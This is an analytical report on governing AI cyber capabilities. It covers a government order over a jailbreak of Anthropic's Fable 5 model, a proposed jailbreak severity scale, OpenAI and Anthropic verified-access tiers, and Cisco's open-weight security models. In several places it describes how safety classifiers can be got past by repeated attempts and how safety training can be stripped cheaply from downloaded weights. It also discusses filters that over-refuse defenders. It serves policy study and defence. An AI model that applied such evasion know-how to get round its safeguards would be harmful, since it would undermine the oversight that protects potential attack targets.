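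Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent legal process based on technical facts. But it argued that if every developer had to recall a model over one narrow jailbreak, essentially all new frontier releases would stop. That seems right, because nobody knows how to build a model with no narrow jailbreaks. One person familiar with the order told Axios it was a "de-facto licensing regime", since other companies would now be afraid to release a model the White House disliked.

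### The replication by weaker models

Anthropic then tested whether Amazon's technique had given anyone a new ability. Many less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese company Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7. Every model Anthropic tried could also write the same demonstration of how to exploit the one flaw. These included Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from the previous year.

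This is strong evidence that the outputs in the report gave attackers little or no uplift. Anthropic had a stake in the result, but it reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government, and either could have contradicted it. The government's decision to lift the controls also suggests that officials were satisfied, though the new filter may have reassured them more than the replication did.

Alex Stamos, the security chief who later criticised Gold Eagle, made a similar argument in an open letter asking the government to reverse the order. Nearly 150 security leaders signed the letter, which accepted that Mythos-class models were good at finding flaws and turning them into exploits but said they were "not uniquely good" at either. That was probably fair for finding flaws, but it went too far for exploits, where Mythos Preview had been far ahead of other models.

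The replication also doesn't show how well the technique would have worked on other code. Some of the vulnerabilities were already public, so descriptions of them may have been in the models' training data. A better test would have asked Fable 5 to fix code containing flaws that only Mythos 5 could find, and counted how many it repaired. The technique would have been harmless if Fable 5 repaired hardly any, but the government would have been right to worry if it repaired most of them, even though Amazon's examples were trivial.

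### Whether the ability can be removed

Moussouris thought the order was misguided for a more basic reason. She thought the prompts worked because they were ordinary defensive requests. Defenders need a model to find a bug, fix it, explain why the fix matters and write a test to confirm it works. She argued that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that trying to fix it would only make the model worse for defence. She said the same was true of every capable model, including foreign and open-weight ones that American export controls can't reach.

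According to Kahn, an unnamed source said the administration regarded Moussouris as a "radical Democrat" and that Anthropic may have made matters worse by consulting her. Her politics have no bearing on whether fixing code reveals the flaw in it.

Anthropic's new classifier is a partial test of her argument. The company trained it specifically to stop the behaviour in Amazon's report and says it blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. In the rest, the model may give some information, but too little to help an attacker. Researchers at CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extremely strong.

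So Moussouris was wrong if she meant that nobody could block this particular technique. But the drawback she predicted did appear, because the classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic didn't say how much more often, so we can't tell whether the company had separated dangerous repairs from ordinary ones or had mostly made the filter stricter.

The 99% figure is also less reassuring because attackers can try the filter repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. In practice the attempts wouldn't be independent, and Anthropic's monitoring might catch somebody who kept trying. But the 99% figure applies only to the technique in the report, and attackers can look for others.

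Blocked requests went to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had just shown could find the same flaws and write the same demonstration. Unless Opus 4.8's own filters blocked the request too, defenders and attackers alike would still get the repaired code and the clue it gave to the flaw. The new classifier therefore probably made little difference to security for flaws as simple as those in Amazon's report.

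Blocking the request could matter more for flaws that Opus 4.8 would miss. It keeps those flaws from an attacker, but it also leaves a defender without a repair that the stronger model could have made. Moussouris's argument is strongest in these cases, because the defender can't simply get the same help from another model.

Two months later, Anthropic moved partway towards her position. Fable 5.1 lets everyone look for vulnerabilities in source code, which is essentially what Fable 5 had refused to do for the Amazon researchers. It still blocks exploit writing, which could hinder defenders when they test a security fix, because a good test can look just like a proof-of-concept exploit.

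Some security experts told Axios they feared that AI companies would remove useful defensive abilities to avoid provoking the government. Fable 5.1 is weak evidence against this, at least for Anthropic. A company with less money or fewer contacts in Washington might be more cautious.

### A severity scale for jailbreaks

The government and Anthropic had no agreed way to describe how bad a jailbreak was. In early July, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale rates a jailbreak on four measures.

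| Measure | What it asks | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools, including weaker models? | Existing tools can do the same | It gives expert-level results or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of attack does it work for? | One vulnerability | Many different tasks |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much work does it take to turn the technique into an attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
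| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker learn the technique? | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted finder keeps it secret | It is already public |

Capability gain is about skill in hacking, while ease of weaponisation is about skill in using AI models. A jailbreak might take an expert in prompting days to get working and then produce an attack that would impress an expert hacker. Such a jailbreak would score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponisation. If most of the model's answers are wrong and only an expert can pick out the good ones, the capability gain is lower, because the attacker still has to supply the expertise.

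The raters add up the four scores to get one of five levels:

- CJS-0, informational
- CJS-1, low
- CJS-2, medium
- CJS-3, high
- CJS-4, critical

Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If "several" meant five, a critical jailbreak would be 125 times as serious as a low one.

If the capability gain is zero, the raters stop and assign CJS-0, however easy or well known the jailbreak is. Otherwise the total is a minimum, which raters can raise but not lower. They may raise it if the jailbreak can't be blocked quickly, becomes more dangerous when combined with another one, or produces a single answer that is very harmful by itself, such as a new and hard-to-find flaw in widely used software.

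*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives examples from both ends of the CJS scale. A publicly shared prompt that turns off a model's safety behaviour for many kinds of attack is CJS-4. A simple database attack like those in common tutorials is CJS-0.

On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would also be CJS-0, even though the key phrase had appeared in the news, because weaker models could do the same things. But someone who believed that the technique could also reveal flaws only Mythos 5 can find would give it a higher score for capability gain, and its publicity would then count against it. The scale wouldn't have settled the dispute in June, but it would have shown both sides that they needed to test whether weaker models could find everything the technique could reveal.

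### Log4Shell in 2021 and today

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in a free logging component called Log4j that a huge number of Java programs used. An attacker could run code on a server by getting it to record specially written text. The flaw became public in December 2021.

Suppose somebody had jailbroken a model that month and got it to find Log4Shell when no other tool or model could. The capability gain would have been large, because the attacker would have gained a way into a great many servers. Even if the jailbreak had worked only for this flaw and so scored zero for breadth, the raters could have raised the final level because the model had found a new, critical flaw in widely used software.

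Suppose somebody uses the same jailbreak today and gets the same answer. Log4Shell is now famous and every scanner detects it, so the attacker learns nothing that wasn't already easy to find without the model. The capability gain is zero, and the jailbreak is CJS-0.

The standard severity scale for vulnerabilities measures the flaw itself, so Log4Shell still has its original base score of 10.0, the same as React2Shell. Anthropic's scale measures what a jailbreak adds, which is more useful for deciding whether to withdraw a model.

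How much a jailbreak helps an attacker can change within days, or even hours, of a flaw becoming public. Scanners could find Log4Shell within days, while many servers still had no fix. A jailbreak that only found the flaw would have added almost nothing by then, even though attackers were exploiting it most heavily. A jailbreak that produced a reliable exploit could still have been useful for the first few hours or days, as the rush to exploit React2Shell suggests. Raters would therefore need to record the date, and sometimes the hour, of each comparison.

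### Who should set the baseline

Because a capability gain of zero cancels the other three measures, whoever chooses the tools for comparison can strongly influence the rating. An AI company would prefer a comparison that makes a jailbreak of its own model look harmless. Anthropic compared Fable 5 with several hosted models that also have guardrails. If those guardrails would normally stop an attacker, the comparison exaggerates what attackers can already do. Open-weight models are a more reliable baseline because attackers can run them without any guardrails.

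The baseline could also rise with every release. Suppose a company launches a model slightly better than its competitors' models. Its jailbreaks get low ratings because they add only a little to what attackers can already do, and soon other companies' models are compared with that one. After several rounds, attackers could have gained a great deal without any jailbreak getting a high rating. Raters could guard against this by also comparing each new model with the tools available a year earlier.

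CNAS proposed that CAISI and the NSA collect reports of jailbreaks, reproduce them, test them on models from across the industry and decide how serious they are. Depending on what they found, the response would range from blocking the technique to limiting access to verified users or, in the worst cases, withdrawing the model from the public.

CNAS would also use four measures, but they differ somewhat from Anthropic's. One is "depth", which is whether a jailbreak works for one exchange, a longer conversation or a long task that the model carries out as an agent. Anthropic's draft has no separate measure for depth, but it probably should, because operations like GTG-1002 depended on a model doing many steps of an attack in a row.

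If the government set the baseline, the NSA would have the same conflict of interest as it did over the cryptographic weaknesses, and the government might keep its reasoning secret. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the White House announced a framework for evaluating frontier AI capabilities but decided not to release it publicly. If companies can't see the standard, they may have to guess what the government objects to, as Anthropic did on 12 June.

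By November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include Anthropic and Amazon, had proposed its own rating system, which Ferreira (2026) describes in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. The system is modelled on the standard vulnerability scale and grades jailbreaks by capability gains, scope and ease of deployment, which closely resemble three of Anthropic's measures. The idea has spread beyond one company, but it is still a proposal, and the companies behind it would be grading jailbreaks of their own products.

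It would be better if a public testing body, such as CAISI or its British counterpart, ran the comparison against a published list of models. Companies could then check their models against the list before release, and outsiders could see whether the baseline was reasonable. The testers could keep the jailbreak secret until the developer had blocked it.

Testing bodies would have to work much faster than the reviewers of Amazon's report, who took more than two weeks. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* describes research in which one of its authors found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple public techniques. With that many jailbreaks to examine, a testing body would have to sort most reports within hours and save the full comparison for those that seemed to offer attackers something new.

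## Verified access at OpenAI and Anthropic

The wording of a request rarely reveals intent, so OpenAI and Anthropic also check who is asking. Under verified access, a tester they have checked can get help that their models refuse to give an unverified user who sends the same request.

OpenAI began offering verified access in February 2026, and Anthropic followed in April. Both have since divided their programs into tiers, with stricter checks for people whose work includes breaking into systems than for people who only defend them.

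### OpenAI's program from February to November

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, its strongest model for security work at the time. Individuals who passed an automated identity check got fewer refusals on security tasks, and a few invited organisations could use more permissive models. Even these users weren't allowed to steal data, spread malware or test systems without permission.

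A week after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, OpenAI announced GPT-5.4-Cyber in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). OpenAI trained this version of GPT-5.4 to refuse security work less often and to analyse compiled software without its source code. The company planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams to its wider trusted access program, but it offered the new model only to vetted security companies, organisations and researchers. According to SecureWorld's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.4-Cyber, Expands Trusted Access Program* (2026), individuals could verify themselves on a website, while company teams applied through an OpenAI representative.

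OpenAI released the next model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, as a preview to defenders of critical infrastructure on 7 May. In *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), OpenAI says it trained this preview mainly to be more permissive and didn't expect it to be much better at hacking than GPT-5.5. OpenAI illustrates the levels of access with React2Shell, a vulnerability that was then five months old. Ordinary GPT-5.5 refused to write a proof of concept and offered to help find vulnerable versions instead. With trusted access, the same model wrote one but refused to try it on a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber also prepared the live test, although in the published example it ran the test only on a practice server. The user didn't say who owned the website or whether the owner had agreed to the test, so OpenAI was relying entirely on checks it had made beforehand.

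The full version, which OpenAI released in June, was better at exploitation as well as less likely to refuse requests. Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* reports that it scored 39.5% on ExploitGym, a test of turning known flaws into working exploits, compared with 25.95% for GPT-5.5.

In August OpenAI put everything under the name Daybreak and created two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders a general-purpose model, at first GPT-5.6 Sol, without the outside filters that screen security requests. OpenAI recommends this tier to most security teams for work such as reviewing code, analysing malware and responding to break-ins. Daybreak Red adds the specialised models, including the new GPT-5.6-Cyber, for people who write exploits and test live systems.

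### Removing the filter and retraining the model

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often each option completed a set of advanced security requests, such as combining several exploits, getting past a login or gaining higher privileges on a machine.

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
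| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the filter made almost no difference because GPT-5.6 Sol is also trained to refuse these requests. Blue leaves that training in place, and the model refused 98% of them on its own.

OpenAI built GPT-5.6-Cyber from GPT-5.6 Sol, so comparing the two shows fairly well what the extra training did. The training raised completions from 2.0% to 95.0%, but Sol already seems to have had much of the underlying skill. GPT-5.6-Cyber did better on ExploitGym and at finding serious unknown flaws, while Sol did better on a harder test of exploiting Chrome's JavaScript engine, at least within the standard limit of 300 turns. Sol also scored higher on a test that graded vulnerability reports, which OpenAI attributes to the cyber model sometimes writing shorter ones.

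These results don't necessarily conflict with CyberDualEval, where nearly all the closed models' refusals came from filters. When a filter blocks a request first, nobody finds out what the model would have done. Many of those requests might have failed anyway, so the benchmark doesn't show how much more help defenders would get without the filters.

OpenAI's test also has limits. The company designed it, didn't say how many requests it contained, and measured whether a model responded, not whether the answer worked. The requests were also much more aggressive than ordinary defensive work, so a hospital analyst who wants to understand a suspicious file would presumably get answers from Blue far more than 2.0% of the time.

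The results show how heavily Red depends on OpenAI's vetting. An advanced request was about 63 times as likely to succeed with GPT-5.6-Cyber as with ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol. Suppose one in 100 such requests from the general public is hostile. To keep the share of requests that help an attacker equally low among Red customers, OpenAI would have to reduce hostile requests to about one in 6,300. It could justify a somewhat higher share because Red has far fewer users and helps defenders far more, but vetting that only halved the share of attackers would fall far short.

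### GPT-6 Cyber

OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, its fourth security model of the year, on 5 November. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that researchers used it to write working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. These exploits could give someone with an ordinary account on a machine complete control of it. GPT-5.6 Sol had produced 166 with the same research tools, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). GPT-6 Cyber also found 81 unknown high-severity flaws in Firefox.

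OpenAI rates GPT-6 Cyber's hacking ability as Critical, one level above the High rating it gave GPT-5.6-Cyber. It therefore offered the model to a small group of customers with Red access first and plans to offer it to the rest later. Organisations with Red access still need separate approval to use this model.

OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑6 Cyber*, emphasises that the company trained the model to stay within the scope researchers set. This addresses a real problem, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. An honest tester needs an agent that won't enter networks other than the client's. But the user sets the scope, and a dishonest user can include any target.

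As OpenAI's models have become more dangerous, passing its identity check has done less to reduce refusals. Under OpenAI's current published rules, Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and both GPT-6.2 models keep their standard safeguards. Only Red changes those safeguards, and individuals can't apply for it. A researcher who works alone can therefore pass every check and still face the same filters as the public on the newest models. OpenAI says it is working on reducing refusals on Astra for Blue customers.

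### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's program originally had a single level. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude* describes it as free, open to applications and meant for professionals whose legitimate work kept triggering the filters on Opus and Sonnet models. On 6 October 2026, Anthropic replaced the single level with three tiers and added Mythos models to all of them. The table summarises the rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

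| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether flaws are real | Penetration tests, red teaming, exploit writing, building attack tools | Attack tests on critical systems such as power grids, and research on the most severe techniques |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
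| Evidence | Identity or business check and a description of the work | The same, plus proof of a serious testing team or firm | Proof of authority to test such systems, and the tasks that Red Team Access doesn't allow |
| User limit | None by default | 75 | 25 |
| Security duties | Multi-factor login, access keys replaced every seven days | Stronger login, company accounts and devices, control of outgoing traffic, background checks | The same, plus single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection |
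| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

Red Team Access covers adversary emulation, which means imitating the methods of real attackers. It presumably permits some of the techniques for evading detection that Fable 5's filters block for everyone, which would help the red teams those filters shut out. Anthropic warns that approved users will still get some mistaken refusals.

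In every tier, Anthropic bans mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (overwhelming a system so that nobody can use it), physical damage, extortion and election interference. Hardly any defenders need help with these, although some companies pay testers to check whether their websites can survive a flood of traffic. Anthropic also bans any request with a stated malicious intent, but attackers can avoid this ban by not stating their intent.

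Members must normally let Anthropic keep their data so that it can look for misuse. Organisations that already have an exemption for Fable or Mythos models can use the program without data retention, but only for internal work.

Internal work means security work on the organisation's own code and systems, or a researcher's bug bounty work within the bounty's rules. Testing a client's systems requires a second approval. Anthropic will grant it if the firm's staff operate the model and the client receives only finished work that those staff have reviewed. It also accepts some defensive products whose users can't direct the model or see its raw output.

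### Three invented applicants

At Anthropic, a bug hunter who works alone and earns a living from bounties needs a paid plan, a government photo ID and perhaps a live selfie, and can expect an answer within about two days. An approved hunter gets Defense Access, which covers checking that a suspected flaw is real and probably includes a minimal proof of concept. It doesn't cover developing a full exploit.

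OpenAI requires individuals to be at least 18, have a paid plan and use a physical security key, a small device that confirms a login. The hunter can get only Blue, so the specialised models are out of reach there too. Founding a company might give the hunter a better chance of access. Anthropic says a testing firm can apply for Red Team Access if it has a recent credit, in its own name, for a published vulnerability. That requirement sets no minimum number of employees, but meeting it doesn't guarantee approval, and the company would also have to meet the security duties.

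A two-person testing firm without such a credit, or a recognised accreditation or membership, must have been a registered business for at least a year and have public information about its services. It must also show a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months. For this route, Anthropic requires at least two testers with offensive security certificates, so both partners need one, regardless of experience.

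The firm then faces background checks and controls on its devices and network traffic. If approved, it can use Red Team Access only on its own systems. It has to apply again to use Claude for clients, and Anthropic aims to decide on that second application in about a week. The firm waits at least three weeks before its first client job, though it may get Defense Access in the meantime.

OpenAI's rules are less clear for this firm. They let a customer test systems it doesn't own if it has explicit permission, but they limit Daybreak to internal use and forbid customer-facing workflows. A penetration test for a client seems to satisfy the first rule and might break the second, so the firm should ask OpenAI before promising the work. OpenAI doesn't publish a list of evidence for small firms comparable to Anthropic's. This gives OpenAI more flexibility, but applicants can't tell beforehand whether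 they have a chance.

The hospital has the easiest application. Its security staff mostly analyse malware, investigate alerts and check which vulnerabilities matter, all of which Defense Access covers. The hospital gives Anthropic its legal name, address and registration number and attests that it meets the security duties. It should probably avoid a Team plan, because Defense Access would then apply to everyone on the plan, including accountants. An Enterprise plan lets it limit access to the security staff.

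Most hospitals won't need Red Team Access. If they hire outside testers, Anthropic wants the testing firm to apply. Running critical infrastructure doesn't by itself qualify an organisation for Specialized Access. Hospitals still need to apply before an incident, because even a two-day review can be too slow. Hugging Face's staff needed answers within hours, and an intruder who breaks in on a Saturday night can do damage before Monday.

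### What the checks miss

A passport shows who an applicant is, but the owner of the system to be tested has no part in the application. OpenAI makes users promise to test only systems they own or have permission to test. Anthropic asks in-house and government red teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, which is also a promise about future work. In May, OpenAI wrote that wider access would require more confidence in which systems users were targeting and whether the work was authorised.

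Companies could also ask testers for the client's approval before each live test, including the addresses and dates it covers. They could then block the tool from attacking anything else. This would add some work for honest testers, but they already need written permission.

Verification also does little to predict a person's future behavior. An approved tester can be short of money a year later, or use a client's permission as cover for looking at a competitor's systems. Anthropic can withdraw access if it sees activity that violates its policies, which is a good reason to keep data.

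The new rules work best against stolen accounts. If the key that ShinyHunters affiliates used for weeks had expired within seven days, they would have lost access much sooner unless they could steal its replacement too. A hardware key helps because a fake login page can't collect it as it can a password. From 15 December, Anthropic will require phishing-resistant login even for Defense Access and will no longer allow long-lived keys. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI also accepts requests only from network addresses the customer has registered.

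None of these controls stops an insider who logs in properly from a company laptop. Anthropic's limit of 75 users and its background check requirement make a dishonest employee less likely, and members can add only people from the team named in the application. With Defense Access, an administrator can add people without asking Anthropic again. In both cases, Anthropic depends on the employer to notice a change in someone's behaviour, or on its own monitoring to detect odd requests. A red team's normal requests already look like attacks, so monitoring will probably be worst at detecting insiders in the group with the most power.

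There is little public evidence of leaked access. thevergetoday.pages.dev's *Openai daybreak security ai*, a copy of a May 2026 article from The Verge, reports that at least a few unauthorised parties got access to Claude Mythos Preview while it was open only to Project Glasswing. Anthropic had picked the project's members, so this wasn't a failure of the identity checks it now uses. Still, if access leaked from a few dozen well-resourced organisations, it will probably leak from thousands of ordinary ones. A company that hosts its model can at least cut off an account once it learns of a leak, which the makers of Cobalt Strike couldn't do when criminals copied their vetted product.

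Neither company's program rules give the number of approved users it has removed for misuse or the number of legitimate applicants it has turned away. Outsiders could learn much more about the checks from those two numbers than from a completion rate.

### Cost, delay and privacy

The most capable models are expensive to run. GPT-6 Cyber costs $20 per million tokens (word fragments) it reads and $100 per million it writes, according to TrustList's *GPT-6-Cyber* (2026). A search that read five million tokens and wrote one million would cost $200 at those rates, before any discount for text the model had already read. That is cheap compared with a professional penetration test, but a volunteer who maintains free software may not have $200 for every search. Certificates, managed devices and background checks also cost money.

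OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* invites critical infrastructure organisations, nonprofits and open-source maintainers to apply for subsidies, without guaranteeing money or access. The credits could pay for the model, but a tiny organisation would still need somebody who knows what to do with the model's findings.

Delay is a minor problem for basic access. AppSec Santa (2026) describes a researcher whom Claude blocked in the morning and Anthropic approved through its program that afternoon. Delay is a bigger problem for Red Team Access, because Anthropic is already missing its two-week target and attackers exploited React2Shell within days. Applying early avoids most of the harm, but only for people who know they will need the model.

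Privacy is harder to fix because the companies need data to catch the misuse that identity checks miss. In April OpenAI warned that it might restrict its permissive models when customers want no data kept. It was especially concerned about people who reach a model through another company's platform, where OpenAI can see less about the user and their purpose. But anyone who stole the conversations of customers' security teams from Anthropic or OpenAI would learn a lot about how to attack those customers.

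Both companies are trying to check for misuse without holding customers' data in the usual way. The Hacker News' *Google, Anthropic, and OpenAI Unveil Cyber AI Models, Safeguards, and Access Programs* (2026) compares Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, Anthropic's planned system for customer-controlled storage, to OpenAI's Private Safety Processing. OpenAI already requires its system for customers who use GPT-6 Cyber without data retention. Both systems are designed for organisations, so they do little for individual bug hunters, who have to provide both a passport and their conversations.

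Researchers who publish under a pseudonym may also have trouble getting credit for their work, however good it is. They could show Anthropic an ID privately and keep the pseudonym in public, but Anthropic wants the name on any supporting evidence to match the name it is verifying. This requirement matters less for Defense Access, which doesn't require a public record.

### Nationality

Anthropic accepts passports and national identity cards, and its rules don't require applicants to be American. But it reviews every application for Specialized Access with the US government. A power company outside the US would have to explain which critical systems it wants to attack in a test, knowing that US officials might read the answer. Some American agencies break into foreign systems, so the company could reasonably decline.

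Anthropic can fairly reply that this tier covers the most dangerous work and that few organisations need it. The power company could still use Defense Access or apply for Red Team Access. But if testing its control systems requires the top tier, an American competitor would find it much easier to decide whether to apply.

Identity checks could also change what happens if the government restricts a model again. With passports on file, Anthropic could block foreign individuals without cutting off Americans, which it couldn't do in June. Americans would be better off, but a government might find such an order easier to issue if it no longer disrupted its own citizens' access.

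### Private companies choosing the defenders

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. A security firm with a stronger model may find flaws that its rivals can't, so the AI companies now influence which firms succeed. They also sell security products, such as Claude Security and Codex Security, so an applicant may be a competitor. Axios adds that selective access lets the companies make money from models they consider too dangerous to sell to everyone.

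OpenAI had anticipated this complaint. In April it wrote that it wasn't "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and promised objective criteria that it would automate over time. Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* (2026) reports that OpenAI also argued against restricting such systems to a small group of approved partners. Seven months later OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Cyber in roughly this way, at least for the launch. The change is defensible, because a model that can write hundreds of Linux exploits is more dangerous than GPT-5.4-Cyber was. But the change also suggests that OpenAI's disagreement with Anthropic was largely about how dangerous the models were at the time.

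Published criteria are better than lobbying. A small firm can read Anthropic's list, see that it lacks a certificate and get one. By using the list, Anthropic also leaves part of the decision to outsiders, including the bodies that accredit testers and award certificates. Those bodies don't sell AI models, though they charge fees and have their own blind spots.

Both companies keep a lot of discretion, however. OpenAI considers an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which will favour a large security vendor over a school district. Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days, but it also decides the new application. An appeal to an outside reviewer would be sensible, particularly for applicants that compete with the company. The reviewer could see the evidence in confidence and wouldn't need access to the model.

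Not every defender has to apply for access. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that OpenAI lets companies such as CrowdStrike, Cisco and IBM build its models into the products and services they sell. A hospital that already pays one of these companies may benefit without going through OpenAI's verification. This spreads the benefits widely, though it also strengthens companies that were already large.

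Google runs a similar program, Fairwind, which had more than 650 partners by September, including governments, health care providers and security companies. It offers them Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, a model that is supposed to be better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them, which would make a leak less dangerous. Shao reports that by November Google was also giving vetted defenders its much larger Gemini 4 Argon without cyber guardrails.

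Applicants rejected by one provider can try another, but the companies look for much the same things. Someone with no registered business, no certificates and no public record will struggle to get the strongest tools from any of them. That person can still run an open-weight model without asking anyone, as Hugging Face's staff did in July.

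## Foundation-Sec-8B and the release of security models with open weights

A defender rejected by every provider's access program can still download a model. In April 2025 the networking company Cisco published Foundation-Sec-8B, a model for security work that anyone could run, study or change without applying for access. It came from Foundation AI, a new Cisco group based on Robust Intelligence, an AI security company Cisco bought in 2024.

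### Training and benchmark results

Cisco built Foundation-Sec-8B from Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report* (Kassianik, Saglam and colleagues, 2025) describes the continued pretraining, which means further training a model that has already learned from general text on a lot of text about one subject. The team collected about 4 terabytes of raw web content and used a small classifier to discard documents that weren't about security. Further cleaning left about 25 gigabytes of text, or 5.1 billion tokens. The team included extra copies of good material on attackers' tactics and techniques.

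Foundation-Sec-8B is a base model, which continues text but doesn't reliably follow instructions. Cisco released a chat version in August 2025 and, in January 2026, a version that reasons before answering.

The table gives the base model's scores on three tests. In the first, a model reads about a vulnerability and names the type of programming mistake behind it. The other two are multiple-choice.

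| Model | Naming the type of mistake | Threat intelligence | General security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.0% | 62.3% | 84.8% |
| Foundation-Sec-8B | 72.0% | 66.2% | 84.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70.9% | 67.8% | 91.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 65.9% | 67.0% | 88.9% |

The extra training helped a lot on the first test, where the small model slightly beat one almost nine times its size. It helped less on the second and not at all on the third, and the model's score on a general knowledge test fell from 61.7% to 59.3%. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* that the reasoning version later reached 75.3% on the first test, against 71.2% for OpenAI's much larger gpt-oss-120b.

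All three tests measure knowledge. None asks the model to break into anything, and Kassianik and colleagues say they didn't design it for coding.

### Intended uses and safeguards

Cisco wanted security teams to use the models to summarise alerts, draft incident reports, rank vulnerabilities and check configurations. Foundation AI's page for the conversational version, fdtn-ai's *Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct*, also suggests "generating red-team attack plans". It rules out malware, phishing and attack plans "targeting specific organizations". But a red team's plan normally targets the organisation that hired it. That organisation's permission is what separates the plan from a prohibited one, and the page says the model "cannot verify the identity or intentions of users".

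Weerawardhena, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) say in *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* that the conversational model had no dedicated safety training beyond basic instruction tuning and no training to resist jailbreaks. It still rejected or safely answered 92% of 400 malicious prompts from HarmBench, a standard test that covers many kinds of harm. Adding LlamaGuard, a separate filter from Meta, raised this to 99%, and Cisco recommends using a filter of this kind.

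These percentages depend heavily on how the test is run. Cisco reports a HarmBench score of 72.43% for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the conversational model's page, but fdtn-ai's *Foundation-Sec-8B-Reasoning* reports 62.75% for the same model. HarmBench consists of harmful requests, so a good score doesn't show how often a model would refuse defenders.

Cisco's safeguards help a company that wants its own staff to use the model properly, but they don't stop someone who wants to misuse it, because that person can leave out LlamaGuard and replace the default instructions.

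### Cisco's reasons for openness

Cisco argued that many security organisations have to run AI inside their own secure environments. A bank investigating a break-in, for example, can use a model on its own machines to analyse logs that may contain passwords and customer records, without sending them to anyone. Cisco also complained that hosted models are expensive and that a provider can withdraw one its customers depend on. Kassianik and colleagues add that commercial guardrails hinder defenders, while serious attackers have the resources to train their own models.

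Cisco also had a commercial interest, since it planned to use the model in its own security products. But the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 supports Cisco's argument, because staff at Hugging Face needed an open-weight model to finish investigating it.

TechTarget's *Cisco, former Google, Meta experts train cybersecurity LLM* reports that the model was also cheap to run, needing only one Nvidia A100 processor, which cost about $8,000. Andy Thurai, an independent analyst quoted there, worried that attackers could use such models to find vulnerabilities faster. But he expected this one to help companies more than attackers, and noted that security teams already had open-source tools for the job.

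### What a download does to guardrails

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer check who has access, monitor use or ban users. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes this loss as permanent.

Removing a downloaded model's trained refusals is cheap. *Public Safety*, part of a report by NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy, cites researchers who removed the safety training from a version of Llama 2 for under $200.

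Open weights also can't be recalled. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that websites such as Hugging Face can remove a model, which is an obstacle for casual misusers. But removal doesn't affect existing copies.

In July 2026 Cisco tried adding an access check to open weights. Its small Antares models search a program's code for a given type of flaw and list the files most likely to contain it. Axios' *Cisco open-sources AI models for bug hunting* (2026) reports that Cisco would let only verified defenders download the two smaller models, and that it worked with US government agencies on the release. Cisco kept the largest model for its own products.

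Cisco reviews each request for access by hand, according to fdtn-ai's *antares-350m*, but it chose the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone who gets a copy pass it on. A Hugging Face user, edwardcapriolo, has posted a compressed copy of the 1-billion-parameter model, *antares-1b-JQ4*, with no sign of an access form. Nothing suggests the user meant harm, and few people had downloaded the copy. Still, Cisco's check now stops only people who don't look for another source. A stricter licence would have let Cisco object to the copy, but criminals would presumably have ignored that licence, as they ignored Cobalt Strike's.

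### Testing what an attacker could turn the model into

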